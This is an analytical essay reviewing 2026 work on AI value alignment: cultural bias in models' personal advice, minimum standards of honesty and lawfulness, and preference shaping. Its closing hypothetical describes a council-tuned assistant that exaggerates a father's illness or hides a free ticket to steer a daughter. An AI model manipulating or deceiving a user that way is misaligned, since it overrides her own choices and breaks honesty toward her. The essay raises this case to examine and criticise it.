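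Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) use "relational" differently in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, to refer to the bond between a person and an AI system. They also discuss what moral consideration such a system might deserve even if nobody can tell whether it is conscious. They cite a study of Replika, a companion app, which found that users' mental health worsened after the company abruptly changed the chatbot's personality. They propose that companies assess such effects, and they work through a sample assessment of one companion system. Their framework could protect users from careless companies, but it does not address whether a chatbot should tell a lonely user to call her family.

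### Whether AI systems give individualist advice

For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026), Jeripity Venkata asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage. The prompts, sent early in 2026, were written in seven languages and represented users from ten countries, and some named the user's country. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist).

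Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for local values, based on the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey. For example, advice to an Indian woman about her career after marriage might score 3.9 against a survey score of 2.08, a gap of +1.82. The average gap was +0.76, so the advice appeared more individualist than local opinion. The average was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini.

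| Users' country | Average gap | Dilemma | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | +1.85 | A woman's career after marriage | +1.85 |
| India | +0.82 | An arranged marriage | +1.78 |
| Germany | +0.68 | Religion or career | −0.04 |
| Japan | −0.43 | Challenging a manager | −0.26 |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. A survey answer and a score for advice have no common unit, even if both run from 1 to 5. If a model gave everyone identical advice that scored 3.5, the paper's survey scores of 1.94 for Nigeria and 4.07 for Japan would produce gaps of +1.56 and −0.57. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models reflect outdated stereotypes of Japan, but a model without such stereotypes could also produce a negative gap.

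The paper's question numbers also don't match the survey's published questionnaire. Question 75, which the paper uses for gender roles, is about confidence in universities. This may be a labelling mistake, but if the scores came from the published questions with those numbers, the comparison with local values fails. The two scoring models agreed only moderately (correlation 0.575).

The models' advice was more collectivist when users named a country outside the United States than in the American baseline. When users also wrote in their own language, Claude's advice became even more collectivist, while Gemini's became more individualist. These comparisons do not depend on the survey.

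Asking people and models the same questions would allow a fairer comparison. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) does this to test whether naming a country moves a model's answers closer to those of people there, using 101 survey questions, four models and 13 combinations of country and language. But a model that imitates Nigerian survey answers well may still give a Nigerian user advice that does not reflect those answers, which is why Jeripity Venkata chose dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata also reads a 2025 Anthropic study of 308,000 conversations as showing that Claude often emphasises personal autonomy, though the study did not compare Claude's values with those of users' countries.

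Even a well-measured gap would not show what the advice should be. Neuman warns that a model that always appeals to rights and inclusion may reflect cosmopolitan liberalism rather than neutrality. But advice that matched the average opinion in each country would not be neutral either. A Nigerian woman who asks whether to leave her husband may be asking a machine because she disagrees with her neighbours.

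### A floor of common standards

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject alignment to aggregated preferences, but they do not want AI aligned to each community's values instead. They argue that sincere and widely shared values can keep a society corrupt or poor. In Iraq and Lebanon, fewer than half of survey respondents said that taking a bribe on duty is never justifiable. An assistant that adapted to local practice might help people pay bribes, which would keep bribery going.

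Some of their evidence is less convincing. They cite the roughly nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt who said that people often get jobs through personal connections, but respondents can report this practice and still hate it.

They propose minimum standards that no community may lower. A system should aim for competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Beyond these standards, it should adapt to different values. They count individualism and collectivism as legitimate alternatives, and they call it incompetent to give career advice that assumes individualism to someone who doesn't share it.

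Critics may object that minimum standards of accuracy, competence and honesty are themselves a product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence belongs to a tradition, but they answer that each standard can be tested against something other than popular opinion. Accuracy can be checked against reality, competence against results, and honesty against the system's own estimates.

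This works well for factual claims but less well for lawfulness, by which they mean that rules apply predictably to everyone. They do not want AI to help people evade legitimate courts, so an assistant could not help the son in the *Analects* conceal his father's theft of a sheep. That may be the right answer, but it favors the governor's view over Confucius's on a question that cannot be settled by facts.

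The floor also excludes less than they suggest. They want AI to refuse to endorse caste segregation, but a state can enforce segregation predictably, and an AI system can describe it honestly and accurately. To rule out segregation, they need another value, such as equal dignity, which has no external test of the kind they require.

### Advice to a daughter

Suppose the woman whose father is going blind asks an assistant how to reach the colony, and her island's council has adjusted the assistant to support family life. The assistant might ask who will look after her parents, as a good friend would. It might also exaggerate her father's condition, or mention the free ticket only if she asks twice.

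Laukkonen and colleagues call this danger paternalism. They answer that a system may hold a user to her long-term goals if she has authorised it, but that nobody else should set those goals. Like liberals, they give the individual the final say. They leave open when a system may resist what she says she wants, and who may define flourishing.

A woman's consent protects her less if the council's AI assistant has already changed what she wants. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI inevitably influences people's preferences, so designers should govern that influence over time. They want AI to change preferences only in ways that people endorse on reflection, and without manipulating them. But a woman who has talked to the assistant since childhood may endorse its view of daughters because the assistant taught it to her. Edelman and colleagues list as an open research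 question how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation.

Kazeev and Phan give the firmest answer to one part of the problem by making honesty a limit that no benefit can outweigh, because a system trained to produce good outcomes will discover that lies sometimes work. Under this rule, the assistant could not exaggerate the father's condition, even to keep a family together. But they allow it to choose what to emphasise and when to say it, so it could discourage her for years using only true statements.

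She would be safer if she could turn off the council's settings or use another assistant without the council finding out. Amugongo and colleagues' rule that patients may refuse without penalty lends some support to this. The council could still ask her to stay, but only openly.
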